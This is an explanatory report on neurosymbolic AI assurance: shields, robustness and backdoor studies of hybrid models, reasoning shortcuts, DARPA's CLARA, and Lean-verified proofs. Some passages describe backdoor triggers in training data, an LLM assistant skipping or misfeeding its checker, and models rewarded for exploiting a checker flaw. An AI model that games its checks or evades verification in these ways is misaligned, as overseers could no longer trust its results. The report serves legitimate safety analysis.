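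Caution therefore explains much of the programs' advantage, but perhaps not all of it. The programs lapped the first training track in 61 seconds, compared with 77 for the cautious networks, and still coped with new tracks. Most of the retraining runs (17 of 30 on one track and 11 of 15 on the other) also failed to produce a network that could finish the track it trained on. Neither the programs nor the networks had a proof that they would not crash, and their safety was measured only in a simulator.

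### Correcting a network's view of a scene

A shield needs the obstacle's location, and DARPA's second precedent deals with that kind of information. *3DP3* (Gothoskar, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that works out the position and orientation of objects, such as a mustard bottle standing next to a box, from a camera image that records depth as well as color. The MIT-based group received funding from an earlier DARPA program, Machine Common Sense.

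3DP3 starts with a three-dimensional model of each object, built from small cubes and learned from five synthetic images. An existing neural network, DenseFusion, supplies a first guess at where each object is. 3DP3 then calculates the depth image the camera would have recorded if the guess were right and compares it with the real one. It makes random changes to the guess, mostly keeping those that improve the match. It also builds a scene graph, which records whether one object lies flat on another. If DenseFusion places a box at an angle, partly sunk into the table, the calculated depths will not match the real ones, and the scene graph will raise the probability that the box lies flat.

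The researchers tested the system on 2,949 real images of 21 types of object. The table shows how often each method located an object to within half a centimeter, for four objects with large gains and two with losses.

| Object | DenseFusion alone | With depth comparison | With depth comparison and scene graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scissors | 20% | 69% | 75% |
| Large clamp | 25% | 64% | 68% |
| Bowl | 50% | 87% | 93% |
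| Pudding box | 70% | 97% | 100% |
| Tuna can | 91% | 80% | 81% |
| Coffee can | 84% | 79% | 74% |

The full system beat DenseFusion on 17 types of object, lost on three and tied on one, with a median gain of 10 points. DARPA's description of accuracy 30–40% above the baseline "in several cases" is fair for a handful of objects. At a looser tolerance of two centimeters, no object's score differed by more than 5 points. Half a centimeter matters when a robot hand grips scissors, but hardly matters when a drone flies past a wall.

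DARPA credited symbolic reasoning with the correction. The scene graph, the most clearly symbolic part of 3DP3, added 3 to 6 points for the four objects that improved most. Comparing the calculated depths with the real ones added 27 to 49. The depth comparison also relies on explicit shape models that a person can inspect, so the gain comes from added structure, but more from geometry than from anything like logic.

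In a second test, on 2,000 synthetic images of harder scenes, 3DP3 did not use DenseFusion's estimates. It was more accurate than DenseFusion in most scenes, which supports the structured model but does not show that it can correct a network. It did worse on a partly hidden cracker box, where it was accurate to within half a centimeter in 37% of images, compared with 59% for DenseFusion.

Gothoskar and colleagues report that their system runs about 20 times slower than DenseFusion, can place two objects in the same space, and was given the identities of the objects in each test picture. Its results are measurements without guarantees, but some come from real camera images, which none of REVEL's do.

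### What ANSR's teams have published

Neither precedent came from ANSR. Most papers its performers have published since 2024 address one piece of the problem, and few report on a complete mission. Cai and colleagues' simulated car search at Monash University is still the most informative test of a whole system, but it measured how many cars the drone found and proved nothing about safety.

Two ANSR-funded papers from the University of California, Berkeley deal with stating the task precisely. *Compositional Automata Embeddings for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Yalcinkaya, Lauffer and colleagues, 2024) represents each task as an automaton, a kind of flow chart. The chart for "Visit the depot, then the bridge, and never enter the no-fly zone" has a box for each stage of progress and a dead end for entering the zone. One neural network converts the chart into a list of numbers, which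 become part of the input to a second network that controls the machine. An operator can then assign a new task without retraining the controller.

*Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a proof that the conversion into numbers is correct. This removes one source of error, since a controller can't follow a task that was converted incorrectly. The proof doesn't guarantee that the trained controller will stay out of the no-fly zone, so a drone would still need something like REVEL's shield.

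*Restructuring Tractable Probabilistic Circuits*, another ANSR-funded paper, from 2024, is about faster exact calculation with probabilistic circuits, which are networks of additions and multiplications that represent probabilities. Software can use these circuits to find the total probability of all combinations that obey a rule, as in the example of two handwritten digits that must total 8, without listing the combinations one by one. The work is mathematical and does not involve a drone.

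*LogiCity* (2024), which DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory supported, is a simulated city for testing neurosymbolic methods against others. Its cars and pedestrians follow logical rules that researchers can change. SRI's TrinityNS combines logic programming with foundation models, but SRI's description of the project includes no results.

Two projects at Vanderbilt University are closest to REVEL, although it is not clear that ANSR funded either. *Real-Time Reachability for Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Autonomous Navigation* (Potteiger, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2025) uses a symbolic planner to choose waypoints and a learned controller to steer between them, including in surroundings for which the controller was not trained. As a safety check, software calculates in real time which positions the vehicle could reach next. REVEL's monitor does much the same,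 but it relies on a safe region proved in advance for one known environment. Real-time calculation is a more promising way to achieve the safety in an "unknown environment" that DARPA described, provided the software has an accurate model of how the vehicle moves.

The other project, *BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), verifies behavior trees, a common way to program how a robot decides what to do next. The robot repeatedly runs through the tree from the top, and each branch tries its steps in order until one succeeds or fails. A simple drone's tree might check whether the drone has reached its goal, ask for a new goal if it has, and otherwise choose a direction. Some steps can be neural networks.

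BehaVerify translates the tree and a model of the surroundings into input for a model checker, a program that explores every possible sequence of events and either proves that a rule always holds or produces a sequence that breaks it. BehaVerify treats each full run through the tree as a single transition, whereas earlier methods recorded every visit to every step. In the paper's small example, this reduces 15 transitions to 2. The researchers compared the tool with an older one on trees of up to 2,055 steps. They also rebuilt a drone controller with more than 30 steps from an earlier study and found a previously unreported violation of its battery-priority rule.

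That breach shows an advantage of proof over testing, because the checker tries sequences that a tester might never think of. But every result in the paper is for a system with a finite number of states. The simple drone moves on a 20-by-20 grid, which allows 160,000 combinations of drone and goal positions. A real drone's position and speed vary continuously, as they do in REVEL.

Serbinowska and colleagues report that the tool can also generate working code from a tree and that they have deployed it on several robots, whereas REVEL's tasks were simulated. The proofs do not automatically apply to a real robot, because they still depend on the model of its surroundings. In the example, a drone at the western edge of the grid stays where it is when told to fly west, because the researchers wrote the grid that way. The model checker could easily prove that this drone never leaves its area,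 but a real drone with the same tree would keep flying west.

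## Tests of the claim that symbolic structure makes networks more robust

REVEL and BehaVerify can guarantee safety only where their models of the surroundings are accurate. DARPA's hopes for ANSR also depended on a broader claim, that rules and background knowledge make a system harder to confuse. Researchers can test this by building two systems around the same neural network, adding a logic program to one, and comparing how much accuracy each loses when conditions change. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory, published one of the broadest such tests in 2025. The laboratory also worked on ASKEM, but it funded this study from its own research budget.

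### Training a network through a logic program

The standard exercise labels each pair of handwritten digits only with their sum. In differentiable reasoning, software turns the program's rules, here the rule of addition, into a formula of sums and products, so that training can use the error in the answer to adjust the network's weights.

Suppose the only digits are 0, 1 and 2, and the label is 3. The network gives these probabilities:

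| | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Second image | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Only "1 and 2" and "2 and 1" add up to 3, so

P(sum = 3) = 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.34

Training adjusts the network to lower the error, −ln P, which is 1.08 here. Raising the probability that the second image is a 2 lowers the error 3.5 times as fast as raising the probability that it is a 1, so the network's prediction for the second image shifts toward 2.

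Each way of reaching the answer, such as "1 and 2", is called a proof. DeepProbLog takes all proofs into account, which becomes slow when there are many. For example, five digits can add up to 22 in 6,000 ways. *Scallop* (Li, Huang and Naik, 2023) describes a programming language based on Datalog, a logic language for querying databases. Scallop can save time by keeping only the k most probable proofs. With k at 1, it would keep "1 and 2" in the earlier example and ignore "2 and 1".

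### The Pacific Northwest comparison

Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025), in *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, built hybrid and plain versions of several systems. Both versions processed the input with the same kind of network. The hybrid then passed the result to a Scallop program, while the plain version passed it to further layers of learned weights.

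Two tasks used handwritten digits. In one, the systems added up two, three or five digits, and in the other they counted how many were 3s or 4s. For photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, the hybrid's network detected 11 attributes, such as "has wheels", and a table linked them to the answer. For leaves, the network detected shape, margin and texture. In the Pathfinder task, the systems judged whether a path connected two dots. In the last task, the systems recognized single spoken words, which the hybrid built up from speech sounds.

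The researchers attacked each finished system with full knowledge of its workings, including the logic program. For most images, the attack could change each pixel by up to 3% of the brightness range. Separately, they tested the systems on the digits, photographs and leaves after applying corruptions such as fog, blur and rotation. The table shows what share of its original accuracy each system lost, so a fall from 80% to 60% counts as a loss of 25%. The hybrid results are for k = 3.

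| Task | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, hybrid | Lost to attack, plain | Lost to attack, hybrid | Lost to corruption, plain | Lost to corruption, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 98.4% | 98.6% | 8.0% | 4.5% | 37.8% | 20.0% |
| Sum of three digits | 97.5% | 97.8% | 18.1% | 6.6% | 48.3% | 35.3% |
| Sum of five digits | 28.3% | 96.3% | 99.1% | 10.4% | 58.4% | 47.9% |
| Counting 3s and 4s in five digits | 97.5% | 98.1% | 31.4% | 9.0% | 27.8% | 14.5% |
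| Photographs | 77.2% | 71.3% | 97.2% | 94.3% | 19.6% | 18.7% |
| Leaves | 86.3% | 81.8% | 60.0% | 70.5% | 30.2% | 29.7% |
| Pathfinder | 72.6% | 73.4% | 71.3% | 99.0% | not tested | not tested |
| Spoken words | 86.2% | 84.8% | 66.4% | 86.9% | not tested | not tested |

The counting task is the best evidence for the hybrid, because both versions were about equally accurate to begin with and the attack reduced the plain version's accuracy by more than three times as much. An attacker can make the hybrid misread a digit but can't disrupt its counting, whereas the plain version learned to count, so its counting can be attacked too. The task of summing five digits shows less about robustness, despite its more impressive result, because the plain version never learned it. Totals of 0 and 45 each come from one combination in 100,000, so the plain version hardly ever saw examples of them.

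The hybrid lost its advantage under attack on tasks other than arithmetic. On leaves and spoken words it was more vulnerable than the plain version at every value of k tested, although some hybrids matched or slightly beat the plain version on clean recordings. On photographs, the attack defeated both. Richards and colleagues write that the plain version kept more accuracy there, but in their figures it scored 2.2% under attack and the k = 3 hybrid scored 4.1%. The table of attributes offers little protection because changing one attribute can turn one valid answer into another. Cats differ from dogs only in having retractable claws, and cars from ships only in having wheels.

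The hybrids did somewhat better under ordinary corruption. But even the smallest loss, 6.5% for counting among two digits, was above the 5% that ANSR allows for changed scenes.

The study also tested the claim that hybrids need less data. On sums of three digits, the hybrid was 91.7% accurate with 5% of the training data, and the plain version was 17.8% accurate. With 25% of the data, the scores were 96.4% and 93.1%. On photographs, the plain version was more accurate at every amount of data, scoring 41% to the hybrid's 30% with the least data. Richards and colleagues conclude that hybrids need less data only when the task has a known logical operation and some answers are much rarer than others.

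### Other direct comparisons

Attackers can also tamper with the training data. In a backdoor attack, they add a small mark, called a trigger, to some training images and give those images false labels, so that the trained system behaves normally except on images with the mark. Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, compared DeepProbLog with matching neural networks in eight attack settings and four tasks. DeepProbLog was more robust on average, but this depended on whether its rules allowed the answer the attacker wanted. For example, if the task is to add two digits and the attacker controls one image while the other shows a 3, a misreading can produce a sum of 12 but not 18, so the rules help only against an attacker who wants 18. The rules also gave little protection against attackers who would accept any wrong answer. In every case the network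 could still learn the trigger, and the rules only limited the damage.

*Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025) makes a similar comparison for LLMs. It tests LINC, a neurosymbolic method in which an LLM translates a problem from English into formal logic and passes it to a theorem prover, on deliberately altered versions of a set of problems. LINC's accuracy changed by less than 5 points with all five LLMs, while purely neural methods generally lost more than 10. But the neural methods were usually more accurate on both the original and the altered problems, so LINC's smaller loss is a weak reason to prefer it. The LLMs in this study are also now old.

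The part of a system that reads the input may matter more for robustness than the logic. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) compares two ways of getting symbols for the same program, training a network through Scallop and asking a foundation model what is in the image. With 3% random noise, not enough to make the images hard for a person to read, the Scallop-trained networks lost significantly more accuracy than the foundation model. On sums of five digits, the noise pushed their accuracy below the foundation model's. In this test, broad training on other data did more for robustness than training through the rules.

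### Learning without a differentiable program

Scallop requires programmers to write the rules in its own logic language. *Data-Efficient Learning with Neural Programs* (Solko-Breslin, Choi and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method without this requirement, called ISED (infer, sample, estimate, descend). ISED treats the program as a black box, so it can be ordinary Python code or even a call to an LLM.

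Suppose an image shows the handwritten formula 1 + 2, with the label 3. The network infers probabilities for each symbol. ISED then samples several readings of the formula and runs the program on each. The readings "7 + 2" and "3 × 3" both give 9. ISED rates each reading by the probability of its least likely symbol, and uses the higher rating as its estimated score for the answer 9. If the symbols in "7 + 2" have probabilities of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.8, and those in "3 × 3" have 0.1 each, the score is 0.3. Since 9 is wrong, training lowers the probability that the first symbol is a 7. ISED outperformed established neurosymbolic methods on 9 of the 14 tasks that could be written in a logic language.

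Pacific Northwest then tried ISED on aerial and satellite pictures of aircraft. *NeuroSymbolic Approaches as a Vector for Assured Artificial Intelligence* (Ly, Richards and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy of 89.7% on the RarePlanes dataset, against 92.1% for a standard network, and 91.1% against 92.5% on the MTARSI dataset. The hybrid made about 30% more errors on the first and 20% more on the second, but an analyst could trace a wrong answer to the attribute that the network had misclassified. The laboratory also built software that generates the table of attributes, and the hybrid model itself, from a description in plain English. That would remove much of the manual work, but someone would still have to check the table.

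A trace of this kind is useful only if the attributes mean what their names suggest. For example, a wrong answer might be traced to the number of engines. But if the network was trained only on labels for the type of aircraft, the attribute named "number of engines" might represent some other feature that happens to separate the types.

### Right answers from the wrong symbols

Richards and colleagues found a clear example of this in Pathfinder. The hybrid's network was supposed to mark the dots and the connections between neighboring pixels, and the logic program would then look for a path. When the researchers plotted the marks, the marks did not match the dots or lines in the picture. The network had learned to switch a single dot on or off in the same region of every image, which was enough to make the program answer yes or no. The hybrid was as accurate as the plain version, so its score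 did not reveal the problem. Its readable structure made the problem possible to find, but the researchers had to inspect the marks to see it.

The researchers suggest that this behavior explains why the attack worked so well on the hybrid. That is plausible, but the hybrids for leaves and spoken words were also more vulnerable than the plain versions, and the researchers report no such behavior in those hybrids.

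Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, call this a reasoning shortcut and define it formally. Let g be the true symbols in an input, such as the two digits, and let α(g) be what the network reads. Let β be the rule that turns symbols into a label. The network has taken a reasoning shortcut if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data, but α(g) ≠ g for some g

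In other words, every label comes out right although the network misreads some of the symbols.

The smallest example has two symbols, each 0 or 1, and a label that says only whether they differ. Suppose the network reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0:

| True symbols | Correct label | Network's reading | Label from that reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | Same | 1, 1 | Same |
| 0, 1 | Different | 1, 0 | Different |
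| 1, 0 | Different | 0, 1 | Different |
| 1, 1 | Same | 0, 0 | Same |

The labels are all correct and the symbols are all wrong. More data cannot help, because the table already contains every possible pair.

If one network reads each symbol separately, it can keep the two values, swap them, or read everything as 0 or everything as 1. The last two always give "same", so swapping is the only shortcut. A network that reads both symbols at once can turn each "same" pair into either "same" pair, and each "different" pair into either "different" pair. That gives 2⁴ = 16 readings that fit the labels, of which 15 are shortcuts.

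### When shortcuts arise

Marconato and colleagues traced shortcuts to four features of the learning problem, the most important of which is the rules. If several combinations of symbols lead to the same label, the label does not determine which combination is correct. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) describes this as a symmetry, in which swapping two symbols breaks no rule.

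The training data also affects whether a network learns the right meaning for each symbol. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a training set with only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network could read the 4 as a 3 and the 5 as a 6 and still get 9. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 fixes the meaning of 5, and therefore of 4. Adding 5 + 3 = 8 then fixes 3 and 2.

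The remaining features are the training objective, which usually rewards only correct labels, and the network's design, which may be flexible enough to learn a strange interpretation of the input. Changing the neurosymbolic method does not help much, because methods that apply the same rules share all the shortcuts in which the network is certain of its interpretation.

*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes an even simpler shortcut, in which a network satisfies a rule of the form "if P, then Q" by never reporting P. For example, a car that never detects pedestrians always satisfies the rule that it must brake when it detects one.

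Shortcuts are common in the tasks researchers use as tests. Marconato and colleagues trained models on complete data until they predicted labels almost perfectly. On sums of two digits, between 83% and 100% of the models had taken a shortcut, depending on the method. None had when the network was made to read each digit separately. The same change worked for a task with three symbols, where the label says whether the number of 1s is odd. Swapping 0 and 1 in all three symbols reverses that label, so a network that treats the symbols alike has no shortcut. Reading the symbols separately would not have worked for the two-symbol example above.

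### How well the remedies work

Several remedies add information or constraints to training. Researchers can label some of the symbols directly, or train on several tasks that use the same symbols. They can also push the network to use all its symbols about equally often (the "balance" remedy below), or require it to reconstruct the image from its symbols. The table shows results for DeepProbLog from Marconato and colleagues' 2023 experiments, with F1 on a scale from 0 to 100. In all the digit tasks, the network already processed each digit separately.

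| Task | Remedy | F1 for labels | F1 for symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums, with 16 of 100 digit pairs in training | None | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| | Symbol labels | 84.9 | 0.1 |
| | Balance | 98.1 | 0.1 |
| | Symbol labels and balance | 91.9 | 88.0 |
| | Symbol labels, balance and redrawing | 95.4 | 96.2 |
| Three digit pairs | Sum only | 68.1 | 0.0 |
| | Product only | 100.0 | 37.6 |
| | Sum and product together | 100.0 | 99.8 |
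| Real driving scenes | None | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| | Balance | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| | Symbol labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| | Symbol labels and balance | 68.3 | 61.7 |

In the first task, each training pair contained two even digits or two odd ones, so a network could read a 4 and an 8 as a 3 and a 9 and still get the correct sum, 12. No single remedy fixed this. The balance remedy made the labels nearly perfect but left the symbols as bad as before, so checking only the answers would have suggested that the system had improved.

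Learning the sum and the product together worked very well, but it does not always ensure that a network reads the digits correctly. Marconato and colleagues' overview gives the pairs 4 and 5, and 3 and 2, and states that only the intended reading fits both the sums and the products, but a network that reads 4 as 5 and 5 as 4 also fits, because neither the sum nor the product depends on the order. A third label, saying whether the first digit is larger, would rule this out. Shortcuts like this are easy to miss when working by hand, even in a toy example.

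The same overview describes a software tool that estimates how many shortcuts a task allows before anyone trains a network, and a 2026 procedure that checks whether any exist. It also describes a way to find the affected symbols by training five to ten networks and encouraging them to interpret the symbols differently. If the networks still agree on a symbol, its meaning is probably fixed, so a person can focus on labeling the symbols they disagree on.

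Andolfi and Giunchiglia's *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) presents the remedy that needs the fewest labels among those with a large measured effect. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, as most networks do internally. The prototype for a symbol is the list for its labelled example, or the average of the lists if there are several. The system then identifies the symbol in a new image by how close the image's list is to each prototype. With one labelled example per symbol, F1 for DeepProbLog's symbols rose from 4 to 96 on sums of even or odd digits, and from 25 to 94 on a task with geometric figures. The method assumes that images with the same symbol have similar lists, which is fair for digits. Prototypes also improved the symbols in the driving scenes, but according to the overview, neither prototypes nor direct labelling removed every shortcut there.

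Driving is the case closest to what DARPA had in mind, and its results are the least encouraging. Labelling the symbols raised their F1 by 21 points but lowered the F1 for the car's actions by 3 points. Some of the labels were also poor, and many scenes that called for a left turn lacked the symbols that would justify one.

### A proof about symbols

Engineers might prove that a car stops whenever its "pedestrian" symbol is on, but that doesn't prove the symbol turns on when a pedestrian is present. If the network was trained on examples labeled only "stop" or "go", it may have learned to turn on its "red light" symbol for pedestrians, since the car must stop for both. The car would still stop correctly, and Marconato and colleagues accept that such shortcuts are harmless if the only goal is accurate answers on familiar tasks. But its explanation would cite a red light that was not there.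 If engineers reused the network in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance would drive at pedestrians while obeying every rule. A verified shield can fail in the same way if the network that locates obstacles is wrong.

The reply is that engineers can fix the meaning of the symbols, and a theorem in the overview supports this. If a task allows no shortcuts of the kind counted above, a system that predicts the labels perfectly must also identify the symbols correctly. The theorem covers DeepProbLog and similar methods, and it assumes that each input determines its symbols and that the symbols determine the label.

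Small errors in the labels can hide larger errors in the symbols. For a network that reads each of k symbols separately, on a task with no such ambiguity, the overview gives an upper limit on the symbol error that grows with the label error to the power 1/k. With two symbols, a label error of 1% could accompany a symbol error of around 10%. In the worst case, excluding all shortcuts takes labelled examples of every combination of symbols, and the 21 yes-or-no symbols in the driving scenes have about two million combinations.

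So the reply holds for small, well-understood tasks and only partly for driving. It also concerns what the network learns in training, not how accurately it recognizes inputs when conditions change. A network that classifies each digit separately, as the one at Pacific Northwest appears to have done, has no shortcut to learn when it is trained to add three digits. The hybrid still lost 35% of its accuracy to fog, blur and similar corruptions.

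## CLARA and the question of where the checking belongs

In most hybrids, a neural network passes its interpretation of the world to a logic program, whose proofs don't cover how the network reached it. On February 10, 2026, DARPA opened CLARA, which aims to extend the logic into the learned part. According to DARPA's program page, *CLARA*, the program would join neural networks, Bayesian models (which calculate with probabilities) and logic programs (sets of if-then rules) closely enough for a computer to prove the answers. Grosof, the program's manager, told prospective bidders that this would turn the industry's approach "inside-out". That same year, AI agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, one of the greatest successes of the opposite design, in which a neural model proposes answers and a separate program checks them.

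### What DARPA is paying for

Military Aerospace's *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* reports awards of up to $2 million per project, for a 15-month first phase and an optional 9-month second phase. Teams in the first technical area develop methods that combine learning and logic, and teams in the second build a software library that lets these methods work together. At two hackathons, each first-area team uses the library to solve a scenario written by outside evaluators. Grosof's sample scenario is a military targeting chain that runs from recognizing a target to checking the rules of engagement.

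DARPA measures the first group of teams in five ways:

| Measure | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs | All answers verifiable, with no more errors than the best existing method | Same |
| Reliability on a combined task | Better than a conventionally built system | Same |
| Kinds of AI in one method | At least one learned and one logical | At least two learned and one logical |
| Computing time | Grows only as a polynomial of the input size when answering | Same, and also when training |
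| Training data | Not measured | Less than existing methods need |

The second measure bears most directly on the dispute. If the conventional system is a current LLM that calls a good reasoning tool, CLARA will compare the two designs directly. If it is weaker, the result won't settle much. Each team proposes its own problem and benchmarks, and the evaluators check the results. One prospective bidder asked whether problems had to be deeper than adding handwritten digits, the kind of task hybrids already do well. In its *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026), DARPA left the depth to the teams, though it wanted problems relevant to its mission.

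DARPA planned to make the awards by June 16, 2026. As of early December, it does not appear to have announced any winners. If work began on June 22 as planned, the first phase will run until September 2027.

### The argument against tacking logic on

DARPA's premise is that attaching a reasoning tool to an LLM gives only weak assurance. Suppose a bank's LLM assistant has to determine whether a loan is legal and can call a program that contains the banking rules. The LLM controls whether the program is called, and without a call there is no proof. It also controls which facts to send and how to report the answer. If it sends a loan of $8 million when the contract says $80 million, the program returns a valid proof about a different loan.

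In its FAQ, DARPA distinguishes the designs by where the reasoning happens. In a tacked-on system, the learned model sends requests to an outside reasoner. In the kind DARPA wants for CLARA, reasoning is "in the guts" of the learned model, both when it trains and when it answers. LLMs are in scope because they are neural networks, but giving one a logic tool is not enough.

The evidence in Grosof's slides is thin. The Regulation W pilot on bank compliance was about 1,000 times faster than existing practice and gave about 100 times fewer false alarms, but existing practice in 2015 was essentially manual. The pilot therefore supports using logical rules without showing that they belong inside a learned model. The slides also cite two 2025 papers that question how well LLMs reason, one of them called *The Illusion of Thinking*. That criticism has not held up well, but the argument about assurance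 doesn't depend on it, since an LLM that reasons very well can still send the wrong figure.

### A proof with probabilities

One of Grosof's examples is a guardrail that forbids a strike too close to a school bus. Suppose the limit is 200 meters and a drone's camera has picked out an unidentified vehicle near the target. A tightly composed system might give this proof:

| Step | Source | Probability | Range |
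|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The vehicle is a school bus | Vision network, camera image at 14:02 | 0.30 | 0.20–0.50 |
| 2. The vehicle is within 200 meters of the target | Position estimate, same image | 0.90 | 0.80–0.95 |
| 3. No strike is allowed within 200 meters of a school bus | Rules of engagement | Certain | |
| 4. This strike is forbidden | Steps 1, 2 and 3 | 0.27 | 0.16–0.48 |

The last line multiplies the first two (0.30 × 0.90), which assumes that errors in identifying the vehicle are unrelated to errors in locating it. A commander can follow each step and see that the doubt is mostly about what the vehicle is, so another look with the camera would help more than a better position estimate. A crude external checker would do worse, because the network would output its best guess, "not a school bus", and the checker would find no violation.

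But an external checker could also accept probabilities. Tight composition adds a way to train the network. If people later establish that the vehicle was a bus and the strike was forbidden, the error can flow back through the proof and adjust the network, as it does in DeepProbLog.

Whether 0.27 is low enough to go ahead is a separate question. A prospective bidder raised it with DARPA, asking how probable it must be that terrorists are using a school before a school bus is allowed inside an attack target. DARPA replied that CLARA's focus was on producing probabilities along with knowledge about them, such as ranges. This leaves the decision to people, which seems right, but it doesn't explain what a "guardrail" guarantees when its conclusion is a probability. The bidder also pointed out that such reasoning guarantees something only if the probabilities are well calibrated. If 80% of the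 vehicles that the network scores at 0.30 are school buses, every step of the proof is valid but the conclusion is badly wrong.

The second technical problem is computing time. Describing every combination of 600 yes-or-no facts takes about 2⁶⁰⁰ probabilities, a number with more than 180 digits. If the facts fall into 60 unrelated groups of ten, it takes only 60 × 2¹⁰, or 61,440. Grosof's smaller example, from a textbook, has five facts: a burglary, an earthquake, an alarm, and calls from two neighbors, John and Mary. A full description takes 31 numbers, but 10 are enough because the neighbors respond only to the alarm. With the textbook's numbers, if both neighbors call, the probability of a burglary is only 28%, because burglaries are rare.

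One bidder objected that the groups are rarely marked in real systems, and that learning them might make the calculation intractable again. DARPA agreed that learning them would be hard, but not that it would necessarily be intractable. Even facts that look unrelated can be wrong together, as when fog hides several vehicles at once.

### Fermat's Last Theorem and the outside checker

Supporters of external checking can point to systems already in heavy use. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs an automatic logic solver a billion times a day as part of the security controls on its storage service. The solver is dependable because it accepts only questions in a simple logical language. Byron Cook, who founded the automated reasoning group at AWS, has argued for checking AI the same way, including in a February interview, All Things Distributed's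 *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning* (2026). In April, he discussed with Software Engineering Daily (2026) how to specify an AI agent's behavior in temporal logic. One such rule might be that an agent never sends a payment before a person approves it.

The most demanding example comes from mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, but a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took a year to repair. In September 2026 Anthropic published a proof that a computer can check from beginning to end. Dozens of Claude agents wrote it in 11 days, in about 13 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs.

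Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules. To prove that the sum of two even numbers, 2a and 2b, is even, a model has to supply a number whose double is the sum. Lean accepts a + b after checking that 2(a + b) equals 2a + 2b, but rejects a + b + 1, however persuasive the model's explanation is. The check is the same whoever proposes the number, so nobody has to trust the model.

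The agents worked on Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University group, describes as a tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. An agent could prove a theorem by assuming several smaller ones, which other agents would then prove. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

The agents made many mistakes. On the last day, one of them approved a lemma that was false as written, and another found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only argued about. If nobody had noticed, the agents would have wasted time on the lemma, but Lean would not have accepted a proof of it.

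Prove2Me checks one theorem at a time, so two theorems could each assume the other and both pass, although neither had a real proof. The agents therefore planned a recheck that would recompile everything from source, match each proof to its statement and confirm that no chain of assumptions was circular. Anthropic rechecked all 29,511 theorems using two independent checking programs. One of them also confirmed that the final statement matched the version of Fermat's theorem in Mathlib, the main public library of Lean mathematics.

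By DARPA's test, Lean is a tacked-on tool, since the agents send it proofs and it accepts or rejects them. Yet the assurance is about as strong as anyone knows how to get. The bank's assistant fails because it can skip the checker or change the question. In the Fermat project, people fixed the question in advance, and nothing counted as proved until Lean had accepted it. So the premise behind CLARA is too broad, because the weakness is in systems that let the model decide what gets checked.

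The distinction between checking inside and outside the network is also less sharp than the premise suggests. Anthropic reports that Claude uses partial Lean proofs to test its ideas as it works, so the checker guides the reasoning from outside the network. A company could go further and train a model on a checker's results.

Kevin Buzzard, the Imperial College London mathematician who began a community effort in 2024 to formalize the theorem, told Anthropic that such techniques would allow rigorous checks of mathematics written by LLMs, which people now check with great effort. DARPA is funding this approach too. UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Team Awarded $5 Million DARPA Contract* (2026) announces a three-year project on AI that helps to discover, formalize and verify mathematics, with Terence Tao on the team. The award is two and a half times the most a CLARA team can receive.

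### What a reader still has to trust

The checker itself can have faults. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits used a fault in Lean to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that Lean can calculate a result with either its ordinary evaluator or faster compiled code. For a tiny slice of text at an extremely distant position, the evaluator returned nothing and the compiled code returned the whole text. Accepting both results gives a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved.

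The fake proof needed an extra axiom that in effect tells Lean to trust the compiled code. A standard command that lists a proof's axioms revealed it. Lean's kernel, the small core that checks proofs, was not at fault. Anthropic's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so it can't depend on this trick. Lean's developers merged a first fix about three hours after the report and completed the repair within five days.

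Trail of Bits found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to review code, and it recommends more work on alternative checkers. These will matter more as models improve, because training that rewards accepted proofs would also reward exploiting a flaw in the checker.

### Where exact statements run out

The statement of Fermat's theorem fits on one line, and Mathlib already contained a trusted version to compare it with. Some software requirements are nearly as exact, such as a rule that no outsider can read a certain file. But "stop for pedestrians" would need a definition of a pedestrian in terms of camera pixels, and nobody can write one. There is also no formula for whether Mauritius would learn lessons from its oil spill.

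The best argument for CLARA is that, where no exact statement is available, a conclusion with sources and well-calibrated probabilities is better than no proof. But CLARA still has the problem, because the bus example depends on what the vision network classifies as a school bus, and training through the rules can leave a symbol with the wrong meaning. DARPA also expects teams to be able to learn rules from data. A proof from a learned rule shows that the answer follows from a pattern in past examples, which is a weaker basis than a law or an order.

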